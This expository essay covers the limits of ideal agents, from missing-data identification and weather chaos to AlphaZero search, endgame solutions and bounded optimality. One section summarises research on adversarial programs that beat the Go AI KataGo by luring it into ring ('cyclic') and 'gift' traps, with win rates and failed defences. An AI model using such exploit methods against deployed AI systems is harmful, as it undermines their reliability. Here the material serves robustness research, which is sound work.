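Suppose that a hospital tries a new treatment but learns the outcome for only 70% of the patients, because the rest never come back. The treatment succeeded in 60% of the cases that the hospital observed. The overall success rate is then

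p = 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × m = 0.42 + 0.3m

where m is the success rate among the patients who never came back. Every value of m from 0 to 1 fits the hospital's records equally well, so p could be anywhere from 42% to 72%. No way of processing the records can narrow that range.

Economists call this an identification problem, meaning that more data of the same kind does not reduce it. If the hospital treated a million more patients and lost touch with 30% of them, it would know the 60% figure more precisely, but the range for p would still be 30 points wide. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) argue from such cases that more computing power does not make up for unobserved data.

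The range is always as wide as the share of missing cases, which can be very large. In a US poll from May 2024, 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people in the sample responded. Without further assumptions, his support could have been anywhere between 0.7% and 99.4%.

Pollsters report a single number because they assume that the people who did not answer resemble those who did. If the hospital assumed this, it would put p at 60%. If it assumed only that m is within 10 points of the observed 60%, it would put p between 57% and 63%. Stronger assumptions give sharper conclusions that deserve less trust, a trade-off Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility.

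Hutter's ideal agent AIXI would also arrive at a single number, because it gives more weight to shorter programs, which favours some values of m over others. Dominitz and Manski reject this weighting because they know of no good reason to think that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. Whether or not they are right, the extra precision would come from AIXI's initial weights, not from data on the patients.

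Dominitz and Manski also predict that AI systems of the current kind will not beat humans at finding credible assumptions about missing data. This prediction has much weaker support than the arithmetic. It rests on their reading of published machine-learning methods, which mostly assume that the missing cases resemble the observed ones, and not on any comparison of people with machines. A system that had read every study of patients who drop out of trials might well choose a better range for m than the hospital's statistician. They do not rule out that some future kind of AI will do better.

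### Choosing without the missing data

Suppose the hospital also has an old treatment, which it knows succeeds in 55% of cases. If the old treatment's rate were below 42% or above 72%, the choice would be easy. At 55%, the choice depends on the rule the hospital uses.

A Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to the possible values of m and picks the treatment with the higher expected success rate. If all values seem equally likely, m is 0.5 on average and the new treatment has an expected success rate of 57%. But if the hospital suspects that patients stayed away because the treatment had failed, it might put the average at 0.25, which lowers the expected success rate to 49.5%.

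The maximin rule picks the option whose worst case is best. Minimax regret compares each option with the one that would have been best in hindsight, and picks the option whose largest possible loss is smallest. If the new treatment's true rate is 42%, choosing it loses 13 points. If the true rate is 72%, staying with the old treatment loses 17 points. Minimax regret therefore picks the new treatment.

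| Rule | New treatment | Old treatment | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes, average m = 0.5 | 57% expected | 55% expected | New |
| Bayes, average m = 0.25 | 49.5% expected | 55% expected | Old |
| Maximin | 42% at worst | 55% at worst | Old |
| Minimax regret | 13 points at most | 17 points at most | New |

These calculations are simple, so unlimited computation would not settle the disagreement. Dominitz and Manski regard all three rules as reasonable and say that decision theorists have no agreed way to choose among them.

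If the hospital can divide its patients between the treatments, the minimax-regret choice is to give the new one to 17 out of every 30. The largest possible loss is then about 7.4 points. If the hospital assigned patients at random and followed up all of them, it would also learn how well the new treatment works, which would make next year's choice easier.

Better data collection would therefore greatly loosen this limit. If the hospital traced half of the missing patients and found that the treatment had worked for 50% of those traced, the range would shrink to between 49.5% and 64.5%. Tracing all the missing patients would reduce the range to a single figure.

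Some data are impossible to collect, however, because nobody can observe how the same patient would have done on the other treatment. If a perfect trial finds success rates of 60% for the new treatment and 55% for the old one, the share of patients whom only the new treatment would cure could still be anything from 5% to 45%. This uncertainty matters a lot if the hospital wants to match treatments to patients, but not if it has to give everyone the same one. Tests that predict who will respond can narrow the range.

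### Predicting the weather

Even with no gaps in its records, an agent may be unable to predict a chaotic system, in which small differences at the start grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every T days, the forecast stays useful for

t = T × log₂(e / e₀)

days, where e₀ is the error at the start and e is the largest error that the user can tolerate. With a doubling time of one day, measurements ten times as precise add only 3.3 days, and ten more days require measurements about a thousand times as precise. Sensors run into the same logarithm that limits exhaustive search on faster computers.

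The meteorologist Edward Lorenz suggested in 1969 that the atmosphere is harder to predict than this formula implies. Small swirls of air change faster than large weather systems, so a small error grows quickly and then spreads to larger scales. As a result, each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before. For example, if the first tenfold improvement added three days, the second a day and a half, and so on, halving each time, all improvements together would add no more than six days. Meteorologists call this the real butterfly effect. The usual estimate of the limit on forecasts is about two weeks. A 2019 study estimated that cutting starting errors to a tenth of today's would extend forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days.

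Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, dispute the two-week limit on weather forecasting. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they adjusted the starting conditions given to GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, to make its forecast match the weather that followed. Ten-day forecast errors fell by 86% on average, and in a smaller set of longer runs the forecasts kept some skill for more than 30 days. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary errors in weather data.

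Vonich and Hakim needed to know the weather being predicted to find these starting conditions, and they have no way to find them in advance. The adjustments also partly made up for GraphCast's own faults. After four days, the new starting conditions had reduced GraphCast's error by 62%, but that of another model, Pangu-Weather, by only 21%.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that AI weather models usually lack the butterfly effect because their training data leave out small, fast changes. They tested this on a simplified mathematical model of the atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on the full data reproduced the rapid growth of errors, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of networks trained only on occasional snapshots of the slow variables. The networks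 trained on snapshots seem to learn the average effect of the fast variables without inheriting their errors.

Pangu-Weather shows a similar trade-off. The version that predicts one day at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that predicts hour by hour does so for only 2 days and amplifies small errors much faster. So even if errors grow slowly in a model, they may not in the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim respond that their forecasts matched records of real weather, not just another run of the model. They suggest that small-scale errors may affect large weather systems less than Lorenz thought. Fits made in hindsight are unlikely to settle the question.

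The amount of data an agent needs, like the amount of computing, can depend heavily on its method. AI models now forecast the weather well from about 40 years of past records, although one estimate had put the minimum for forecasting from records alone at about 10³⁰ years. That estimate assumed a method that looks for a past day almost identical to today. The AI models instead learn general patterns, and can apply what they learn from storms in one region to another.

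Free computation would allow much finer weather simulations and the best possible estimate of current conditions from the available measurements, but it would not measure the air between the sensors. Better instruments would extend forecasts further ahead, though probably with diminishing returns. An agent that needs to know only how often it rains in April does not need a forecast for any particular day.

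### A world larger than the agent

AIXI exchanges signals with its environment but is not part of it. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares such an agent to Alexei, a player who can hold an entire video game in his head. A real agent is more like the paper's other character, Emmy, who is made of the same material as the world she lives in. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store an exact, detailed model of it.

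By Lloyd's estimates, if his ultimate laptop were used to model the observable universe, each of its bits would have to represent about 5 × 10⁵⁸ bits outside it.

A short description can sometimes capture something very large, as a few lines of code can generate a billion digits of π. Demski and Garrabrant accept that a small agent might know the true laws of physics and the exact starting state of the universe, and lack only the ability to work out what follows from them. Free computation would remove that difficulty, but the agent would still have to learn the starting state, and measuring everything would take at least as much storage as the short description was meant to save.

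Missing the true model causes trouble even for an agent that reasons perfectly, because the usual guarantees for Bayesian inference assume that the true world is on the agent's starting list of possibilities. Suppose that a coin is fair, but the agent believes that it lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time. Every head doubles the odds of the first hypothesis and every tail halves them, so the odds after any number of tosses, if they started even, are

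2^(heads − tails)

Ten more heads than tails make the agent 99.9% sure of the first hypothesis. But if the coin is fair, tails will later lead by ten, and the agent will be just as sure of the second. It will keep swinging between the two, however many tosses it sees and however much computation it has. Adding the fair coin to its list of hypotheses would stop the swings, but an embedded agent often cannot add the true world to its list. Demski and Garrabrant mention such endless swings as one danger, along with badly wrong estimates of averages and causes.

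Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), proposed the big world hypothesis, that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. In a summary of a talk by Javed, the Canadian AI institute Amii (2023) adds that such an agent cannot represent the best policy even with infinite data. It should therefore keep learning and adjust its approximation to the part of the world it currently faces.

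Javed and Sutton expect this to remain true as computers grow, according to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025). One reason to agree is that new computers are part of the world and make it more complicated. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025), the limit holds for agents of any size, because an environment always has more capacity than any agent inside it. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts this view with the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that AI models are converging on a shared picture of reality. If that is right, an agent might one day train in a simulation and then act in the real world without further learning. The two views are at least partly compatible, since models could converge on a picture that is good enough for most purposes but leaves out nearly everything.

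How much the limit matters depends on the task. The rules of chess fit easily into any computer, and the weather models forecast better when their data left out most of the detail. More sensors and memory help when the agent has left out something relevant, but no agent can know in advance everything that will be relevant.

### Rivals who reason equally well

Other agents are the hardest part of the world to model, because they respond to what the agent does. If two players of rock-paper-scissors could each predict the other's next move, both would win, which is impossible. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a map of an unfinished road whose builders will see the map and build the road differently, so that no map of it can be accurate, however much its maker knows.

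If two rival agents each try to predict the other by simulating it, each simulation contains a simulation of the other, and neither ever finishes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a related problem with AIXI. AIXI considers only environments that a computer could run, and no computer can run AIXI, so it never considers an environment that contains a second AIXI.

In 2015 three researchers found a theoretical way for agents to reason about one another without an endless regress. Each agent consults an imagined device called a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that use the same device and answers at random where any definite answer would contradict itself. The agents need unlimited processing power, which they would have if computation were free, but they still cannot always tell what a rival will do.

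Game theory also uses randomness to solve rock-paper-scissors. If a player chooses each move at random a third of the time, her opponent will on average win, lose and draw equally often, whatever he does. If both play this way, neither can gain by changing strategy, which makes this a Nash equilibrium. So an equilibrium can define a rational strategy even for the rivals Simon worried about, who outguess each other without limit, but that strategy includes being unpredictable.

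A more capable agent still gains from a rival's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, if a rival plays rock 40% of the time and the other two moves 30% each, always playing paper wins 40% of games and loses 30%. The advantage disappears if the rival notices and corrects the habit. An advantage from better sensors can also disappear. An agent with a camera fast enough to read the rival's hand as it opens would win nearly every game until the rival covered her hand or used the same camera.

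Two agents can want the same thing and still be unable to work out what to do. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right. With unlimited computing power, each would find both solutions immediately but have no way to choose between them without a signal, such as a wave of the hand.

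## How do superhuman game programs choose moves, and how near are they to perfect play?

In board games such as chess and Go, the main limit on choosing the best move is computation. Both players know the rules exactly and see the whole board, and nothing happens by chance, but there are far too many possible sequences of moves to check them all. The best game programs therefore show how machines far stronger than any person deal with this limit.

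### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, taught itself chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. It combines a neural network with a tree search, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) explain in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. For a given position, the network assigns each legal move a probability, called its prior, which is a guess at how promising the move is. It also returns a value, an estimate of the result the player to move can expect.

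The tree search looks at what might follow from the current position. It consists of many simulations, each with four steps:

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows moves that are already in the tree. At each position it picks the move with the highest score under a rule called PUCT, until it reaches a position that it has not examined.
2. It adds this position to the tree.
3. The network returns priors and a value for the new position.
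4. The program goes back along the path and adds the new value to the average of every move on it.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the common form of the PUCT rule:

score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the average value of the positions examined after move a, P(a) is the prior, N(a) is the number of simulations that have gone through move a, and N is the total for all moves from the position. The term after the plus sign is a bonus that is larger for moves the network rates highly and shrinks as the search examines a move more often. The constant c scales the bonus.

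Suppose that c is 1.5 and that 100 simulations have passed through a position. Two of its moves have these figures:

| Move | Value | Prior | Simulations | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.2 | 60 | 1.5 × 0.2 × 10 / 61 = 0.05 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.3 | 19 | 1.5 × 0.3 × 10 / 20 = 0.23 | 0.73 |

If the other moves all score lower, the program examines B next, even though A has done better so far. If B's average stayed at 0.50, B would receive 29 simulations in a row before A had the higher score again. If those simulations found a strong continuation, B's average would rise and B would receive many more simulations.

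When AlphaZero reaches its time or simulation limit, it plays the move with the most simulations. If it had stopped after the first 100 simulations, it would have played move A. A high average from a few simulations may be luck, so AlphaZero requires more evidence to play a move than to examine one.

Programs differ in how much they explore. KataGo, an open-source Go program with a similar design, used an exploration constant of 1.1, according to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019). MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, starts at 1.25 and raises the constant slowly, to about 1.29 after 800 simulations. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues introduced MuZero in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). They note that this type of search converges on perfect play as the number of simulations grows without limit. This does not guarantee perfect play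 at any particular number of simulations.

AlphaZero is therefore a heuristic searcher guided by learned estimates. It isn't a satisficer, because it has no aspiration level.

The estimates come from games that the program plays against itself, with 800 simulations per move. After each game, training adjusts the network to reduce

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a)

where z is the result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), v is the value that the network predicted, π(a) is the share of simulations that went to move a, and p(a) is the prior. (The full formula also penalizes large weights in the network.) Lowering the loss moves the values towards real results and the priors towards the moves that the search favoured. The improved network then guides a better search, which produces better training data. For chess, AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself in nine hours, on 5,000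 specialized chips.

The aim is the same in every position of every game. A win by one point in Go counts as much as a win by fifty, so the program gains nothing by taking risks for a larger margin.

AlphaZero needs the rules to work out what position each move leads to, whereas MuZero learns a substitute for them. Its network predicts the value, the priors and any immediate reward after a series of simulated moves, without having to reproduce the board. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go.

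### Examining fewer positions

Before AlphaZero, the strongest chess programs combined very fast search with evaluation rules that people had written and tuned. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined more than 100 million positions a second. Stockfish, the leading program when AlphaZero appeared, examined 70 million a second, while AlphaZero examined 80,000.

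Deep Blue and Stockfish relied on alpha-beta search, which skips moves that cannot affect the decision. If a program has found a move that guarantees a draw, and then finds that a second move allows the opponent a winning reply, it can drop the second move without checking the other replies. This shortcut is safe, but Stockfish also used riskier ones, such as searching less deeply after moves that looked unpromising, so it too was a heuristic searcher.

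AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish at one minute per move, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. It could examine about 4.8 million positions per move, compared with about 4.2 billion for Stockfish. Both figures are a tiny fraction of Simon's 10²⁴ continuations.

The number of positions each program searched doesn't measure its total computation, because AlphaZero's network does far more work on each position than Stockfish's evaluation did, and the two programs ran on different hardware. The match showed that a program can play better chess by spending more of its computation on choosing which positions to examine. Silver and colleagues call this arguably more "human-like", though Simon's own search, of fewer than 100 continuations, was much more selective.

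AlphaZero also handles mistakes in its estimates differently from alpha-beta search. Alpha-beta search assumes that each side will choose its best option, so a single badly overvalued position can determine the result. AlphaZero averages the values of all the positions it has examined after a move, and Silver and colleagues think many of the errors then cancel out.

The two designs have since moved closer together. Stockfish now evaluates positions with a neural network as well, although a small one that runs fast on ordinary processors, as Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) explain in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*

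### What more computing power buys

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how playing strength grows with computing power in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens to connect their own two sides of the board. Larger boards make Hex harder, so Jones could vary the difficulty by changing the board size. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style agents on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and had snapshots of them play around 700 million games against one another.

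Jones measured strength in Elo points, the rating system of chess. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the probability that it wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo points. Doubling the computation therefore adds 500 × log₁₀ 2, or about 150 points, which gives the stronger agent about a 70% chance of winning. Jones rounds this to two thirds and points out that a simple lottery gives the same odds. If each player draws one random number per unit of computing power and the highest number wins, a player with twice the computing power wins exactly two thirds of the time.

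Strength in Hex, like the depth of a brute-force search, thus grows with the logarithm of computing power. Unless the agents are already close to perfect play, a thousand times as much training computation would still add 1,500 Elo points, enough to win more than 99.9% of games against a rival without the extra computation.

The computation needed for perfect play rose about sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and one column. Going from 8 × 8 to 9 × 9 adds 17 cells, which multiplies the number of ways to fill the board by 3¹⁷, or about 129 million. Learning therefore avoided most of the combinatorial explosion, but the computation still grew exponentially with the board's width. If the pattern continued, a 19 × 19 board would need about 280 million times as much computation as a 9 × 9 one.

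On a 9 × 9 Hex board, an agent could learn to play almost perfectly in under three hours on one graphics card. In Jones's tests, the best agents matched MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to this size, over 128 games. A match that short could miss rare mistakes, and MoHex was not designed to steer the agents into positions they misjudged.

*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) later reported similar patterns in two other games, Connect Four and Pentago. If the same law holds for Go, chess and shogi, AlphaZero's network was up to a hundred times too small for the computation DeepMind used to train it. However, a larger network takes longer to evaluate each position, which matters in timed games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that such laws let developers choose the best network size for a given training budget before training.

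Developers can also use more computation during the game. In Jones's experiments, an agent trained with ten times as much computation needed only about a fifteenth as much search to play equally well. As a trained agent searched more, its strength rose along an S-shaped curve that flattened near perfect play. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) later showed that a formula could extrapolate this curve accurately.

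The benefit of more search depends on the game. In Go, MuZero kept improving with searches of up to ten seconds per move, a hundred times longer than in training. In 57 Atari video games, it stopped improving at around 100 simulations per move, and longer searches made it slightly worse. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that its learned model was less accurate for Atari than for Go. If so, more computation during play cannot remove this limit, because a longer search would still rely on the model's mistaken predictions.

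Strong networks need little search during a game because training has already replaced much of it. MuZero played Atari games well with a single simulation, choosing moves directly from its network's output. KataGo's recent networks need only about 64 simulations (called visits) per move to beat the best humans.

### Measuring the distance from perfect play

Beating every human doesn't show how close a program is to perfect play. Game researchers at the University of Alberta (2024) say that nobody can measure this in general for chess or Go, because nobody knows what perfect play is in the opening and the middle game. But Haque, Wei and Müller (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, infer from self-play games that even the best programs must make mistakes, because two perfect players would get the same result every time.

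The same reasoning applies to the 100 games of Go that AlphaZero played against an earlier program, AlphaGo Zero. White won 52 games and Black won 48, with no draws. With perfect play, the same colour would win every game, so in at least 48 games one of the programs made a mistake that turned a theoretically won position into a lost one.

For some games, computers have found perfect play. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, lists three grades of solution. A game is ultra-weakly solved if the result of perfect play from the starting position has been proved, even if no one knows how to achieve it. It is weakly solved if there is also a practical method for achieving that result. It is strongly solved if the result of perfect play is known for every position that can arise. Schaeffer and colleagues weakly solved checkers in 2007, after many years of computation, and showed that perfect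 play ends in a draw.

A weak solution takes much less work than checking every game. Othello has roughly ten legal moves per turn and 58 turns, so there are roughly 10⁵⁸ possible games. To prove that one player can at least draw, a program has to consider all the opponent's moves but needs only one good answer to each. It therefore follows about ten lines for every two turns instead of 100, or about 10²⁹ in total. It then has to do the same for the other player. Many lines also lead to the same position, which saves more work.

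Takizawa claims to have weakly solved Othello as a draw. Of the 2,958,551 positions that can arise after ten moves, Takizawa selected 2,587 whose predicted results, if correct, would together prove that the game is a draw. To confirm the predictions, a modified version of Edax, a strong Othello program, solved about 1.5 billion later positions exactly. It examined around 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions, roughly one in seven billion of the estimated 10²⁸ possible positions.

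Takizawa calls the result only just a weak solution, because the finished program still needs a lot of computation in some positions. The program never loses, but it may fail to exploit an opponent's mistake. Hardware errors could have affected the computation, though Takizawa thinks they are very unlikely to have changed the result. Human experts had already predicted a draw.

Some positions that Edax rated as one-sided took unusually long to solve. Takizawa suspects that Edax's evaluation function makes large, systematic errors in positions that rarely occur in real games.

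Chess is too large for this method at present, but its endgames are not. Programmers have worked backwards from finished games to build tables of the correct result for every position with up to seven pieces, including the kings. revoof announced the first free set in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, a post on the chess site Lichess. A program with these tables plays such endings perfectly by looking up the result of each move. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) explains that ordinary chess programs do not guarantee perfect play.

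Haque and colleagues used the tables to test Leela Chess Zero, a program that volunteers built on AlphaZero's design and that had passed AlphaZero's published strength by 2020. They tested it on about 20.7 million positions with three or four pieces, in which at least one legal move would be a mistake, meaning that it would turn a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. The table gives the totals for a barely trained network and a strong one.

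| Network | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2,062,448 (10%) | 171,949 (0.8%) |
| Strong | 47,586 (0.23%) | 714 (0.003%) |

The strong network made fewer mistakes without search than the weak network made with it. With search, the strong network erred about once in 29,000 positions. It made no mistakes with three pieces on the board, and most of its errors came in endings with a king and a pawn on each side.

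Search occasionally made the choice worse. In one ending, the network's priors favoured the winning pawn move, but its value estimate favoured a king move that only draws. With up to 1,600 simulations, the program chose the king move. It needed about 2,700 simulations to settle on the pawn move, because the search had to reach far enough ahead to confirm the win.

Sadmine and colleagues compared the chess programs Leela and Stockfish on endings with up to five pieces. Without search, Stockfish chose a move that gave up the win in about 1.5% of won positions and the draw in 1.7% of drawn ones, while Leela did so in 1.3% and 1.1%. The worst case was drawn endings with a queen against a rook, where Stockfish chose a losing move in 9.6% of positions and Leela in 4.6%. In the four endings tested with search, searching 400 positions per move sharply reduced both programs' errors. The researchers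 limited both programs to a rating of about 2,850 to keep the comparison fair, so the figures do not describe either program at its strongest.

These are small endings, and there are probably more undetected errors in the full game. *Chess AI* (2021) describes a puzzle in which Leela examined 60 million positions without finding a forced checkmate. The network had given the correct first move a prior of 7.4% and another move 15.8%, and 92.5% of the search went to the other move. Leela missed the checkmate because its search is selective, which is usually an advantage. *Chess AI* also reports that Leela can find the best line after examining far fewer positions than Stockfish. *Impartial Games* (2022) gives further examples, in which Leela struggles to find a winning chess move because the answer depends on whether a count is odd or even.

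### Beating a superhuman Go program

The endgame tables test programs on every position of a given type. An opponent can do more damage by looking for positions that a program misjudges and steering the game towards them. In 2022, researchers did this to KataGo by training an adversary, a program whose only purpose was to beat one fixed version of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its replies, but it had no access to the network's weights.

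The adversary won 97.3% of games against a KataGo that used 4,096 visits per move, far more than KataGo needs to beat any human, according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. The adversary is a poor Go player in general and loses to amateurs. It wins by getting KataGo to build a ring of connected stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo's network treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. Researchers call this the cyclic attack.

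The weakness remained even with much more search. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports a version of the attack that can win when KataGo uses 10 million visits per move. One of the researchers learned to carry it out without a computer and beat several superhuman programs with it.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already tried the simplest, which was to start a small share of the training games (0.08% at first) from positions with the dangerous rings. The resulting networks defended well against the original adversary, but new adversaries beat them. One of these used a gift attack, which does not involve rings. In this attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and the rules against repeating a position then stop it from taking a stone back.

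The second defence was an arms race of nine rounds, in which the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the new KataGo. KataGo's network detects local patterns, which might explain why it misjudges large rings, so for the last defence they trained a Go program with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. This program needed 32,768 visits per move to reach the level of top human players.

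| Program under attack | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on rings | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on rings | New cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on rings | New cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more such training | Larger cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
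| KataGo after nine rounds | Final-round cyclic | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Newly trained cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Newly trained cyclic | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer program | Adapted cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

Most figures in the table come from Tseng and colleagues, and the 27% comes from their summary, *Beyond the Board*. The defences forced attackers to use more computation, and searching longer protected KataGo against some attacks, such as the one by the newly trained adversary after the nine rounds. But that adversary had used less than 5% as much computation as went into training its victim, and the gift adversary had used 6%. Attacking took much less computation than building a program that could withstand the attack.

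KataGo learned to beat each fixed adversary fairly easily, but it didn't learn to defend against such attacks in general. To a human, the rings of stones look much alike and are equally easy to deal with. In a comment on the LessWrong version of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer wrote that the newly trained attack and the one on the transformer were still attacks on rings. According to Tseng and colleagues, ruling out KataGo's type of network as the cause leaves training by self-play as a likely one. A program that only plays itself may seldom meet an opponent that tries to exploit its blind spots.

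They suggest training against a much wider range of attacks or a population of different opponents, or letting a program keep learning while others try to exploit it. The January 2025 version of their paper still reports no defence that holds up against a newly trained adversary.

These defeats limit how close KataGo can be to perfect play. A perfect player would never lose a game that the rules allow it to win or draw, whatever its opponent did. Average results against ordinary opponents can hide a large weakness, because those games contain few positions where it matters.

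Nothing suggests that KataGo stopped trying to win in the games it lost. Kellin Pelrine, the human expert who learned the gift attack, relied on it playing to win. The *Adversarial policies in Go* website explains that KataGo does not fight too hard for more territory when it is ahead, which let him take the areas he needed for the attack. KataGo's moves were sensible for a player in the lead, but its estimate of who was ahead did not account for the trap.

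A longer search can correct such an estimate only if it reaches the position where the trap closes. Gwern Branwen suggested in the same LessWrong discussion that the newer attacks may delay the collapse for enough moves that the network doesn't detect a problem, and that the search then explores the crucial moves so little that it misses them too. If he is right, the selectivity that lets KataGo beat professionals with 64 visits a move also helps explain why it can lose with 65,536.

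## What is the best program for a limited machine, and which heuristics would it use?

AlphaZero had a minute for each move in its match against Stockfish, and its designers had decided in advance how it would use that minute. Researchers in AI and psychology have tried to work out how a machine with a given speed and memory should think to do as well as it can. An answer would also help predict how trained systems will think, because training pushes a system towards programs that do well on its hardware.

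### Deciding how long to decide

The statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1971 that a rational agent should maximize expected utility while accounting for the time and effort it spends deliberating. He called this Type II rationality, in contrast to Type I, which ignores that time and effort. For example, a driver who spends ten minutes planning a route that saves her five loses five minutes overall.

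Good's standard seems to lead to a regress. The driver should first work out whether planning is worth the time, but that takes time too, so she should first work out whether that calculation is worth the time, and so on. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022) counts this among the paradoxes of bounded rationality.

Even the first step of the regress can take a lot of computation. Russell and Subramanian interpret Good's proposal as a pair of machines, one that examines chess positions and another that decides which positions to examine. A Type II rational player would examine exactly those positions that lead to the best move it could find before its time runs out. Finding these positions may be harder than choosing a good move. Good's fairly simple rule for directing the search was nearly practical but far from optimal. He could not justify using it by his own standard, because for any single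 move there would be a better series of computations.

### Judging programs instead of decisions

Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by evaluating the program that makes all the decisions. Whatever thinking a program does about its own thinking is part of the program, and the time it takes affects the results. They call a program bounded-optimal if no other program that the machine can run would do better:

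l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that M can run

Here M is the machine, E is the set of situations it may face, with their probabilities, and V is the expected utility of running program l on M in those situations. "Argmax" means the program with the largest V. Economic man behaves in the best conceivable way, even if no program could carry out that behavior in time.

A computer that plays tournament chess with 8 megabytes of memory can store about 67 million bits, so it can hold any one of 2^67,108,864 different programs. Only a tiny fraction of them play legal chess, but at least one has the best expected results, so the machine can meet the standard by definition. Nobody can find that program by comparing them all, since Lloyd estimates a limit of about 2³⁹⁹ operations for the whole universe.

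The utility function in this definition belongs to whoever is judging the program, and the program need not contain one. The best program for a small machine may be a list of crude rules, so an agent could maximize utility as well as its hardware allows without ever comparing the expected utilities of two actions.

Limits can also change what the best behaviour is. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. If players without limits play a known number of rounds, the only equilibrium is for both to defect every time. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem about players that are simple machines with a fixed number of internal states. If that number is less than exponential in the number of rounds, an essentially cooperative equilibrium also exists. More computing power could then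 leave both players worse off.

### Sorting mail against the clock

Russell and Subramanian worked out the best program for a machine that sorts mail. The machine reads the postcode on each envelope and sends the letter to a bin, and it jams if the next letter arrives before it has dealt with the last one. It has several neural networks for reading postcodes, and the slower ones are more accurate. A program is a list of networks to run in order. When the machine detects the next letter coming, it acts on the answer from the best network that has finished.

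If the machine knows exactly when the next letter will arrive, it should run only the most accurate network that can finish in time. If there is no deadline but each second of running time reduces the value of the result by a fixed amount c, it should run the network with the highest value of q − c·t, where q is the network's accuracy and t is its running time.

In Russell and Subramanian's example, network A is right 20% of the time and takes 2 seconds, B is right 50% of the time and takes 5, and C is right 70% of the time and takes 7. Suppose the deadline is unpredictable, with the next letter arriving after 3 seconds half of the time and after 10 seconds otherwise.

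| Program | Accuracy if 3 seconds | Accuracy if 10 seconds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| C | 0% | 70% | 35% |
| A, then B | 20% | 50% | 35% |
| A, then C | 20% | 70% | 45% |

The best program runs A, the worst network, first so that it has an answer if a letter arrives early. When it has time to finish C, it discards A's answer. Running all three networks would be worse, because C would not finish until 14 seconds had passed.

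In a simulation with 40 networks, the best sequence of networks earned about 7% more per second than the best single network on the same hardware, at the ideal pace of around six letters a minute. Its advantage grew as arrival times became less regular. Russell and Subramanian suggest that an agent in an unpredictable world should generally have default responses ranging from crude to sophisticated.

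Finding the best sequence was easy in this case. There is always a best sequence in which accuracy increases from one network to the next, so a search over 40 networks only needs to consider about a trillion candidates. Dynamic programming finds the best of them in roughly 1.3 million steps.

The machine can also learn its networks from examples. If each learned network is within ε of the best possible one with the same running time, and the machine's estimates of accuracy are off by at most δ, the resulting program falls short of the ideal by at most ε + 2δ. The δ counts twice because the machine may overrate the sequence it picks and underrate the one it should have picked.

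### Allowing for a faster machine

Strict bounded optimality is fragile, because a small change to the hardware can change which program is best. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser standard that ignores constant factors, as complexity theory does. A program l is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there is some fixed number k such that

V(l, kM, n) ≥ V(l′, M, n)

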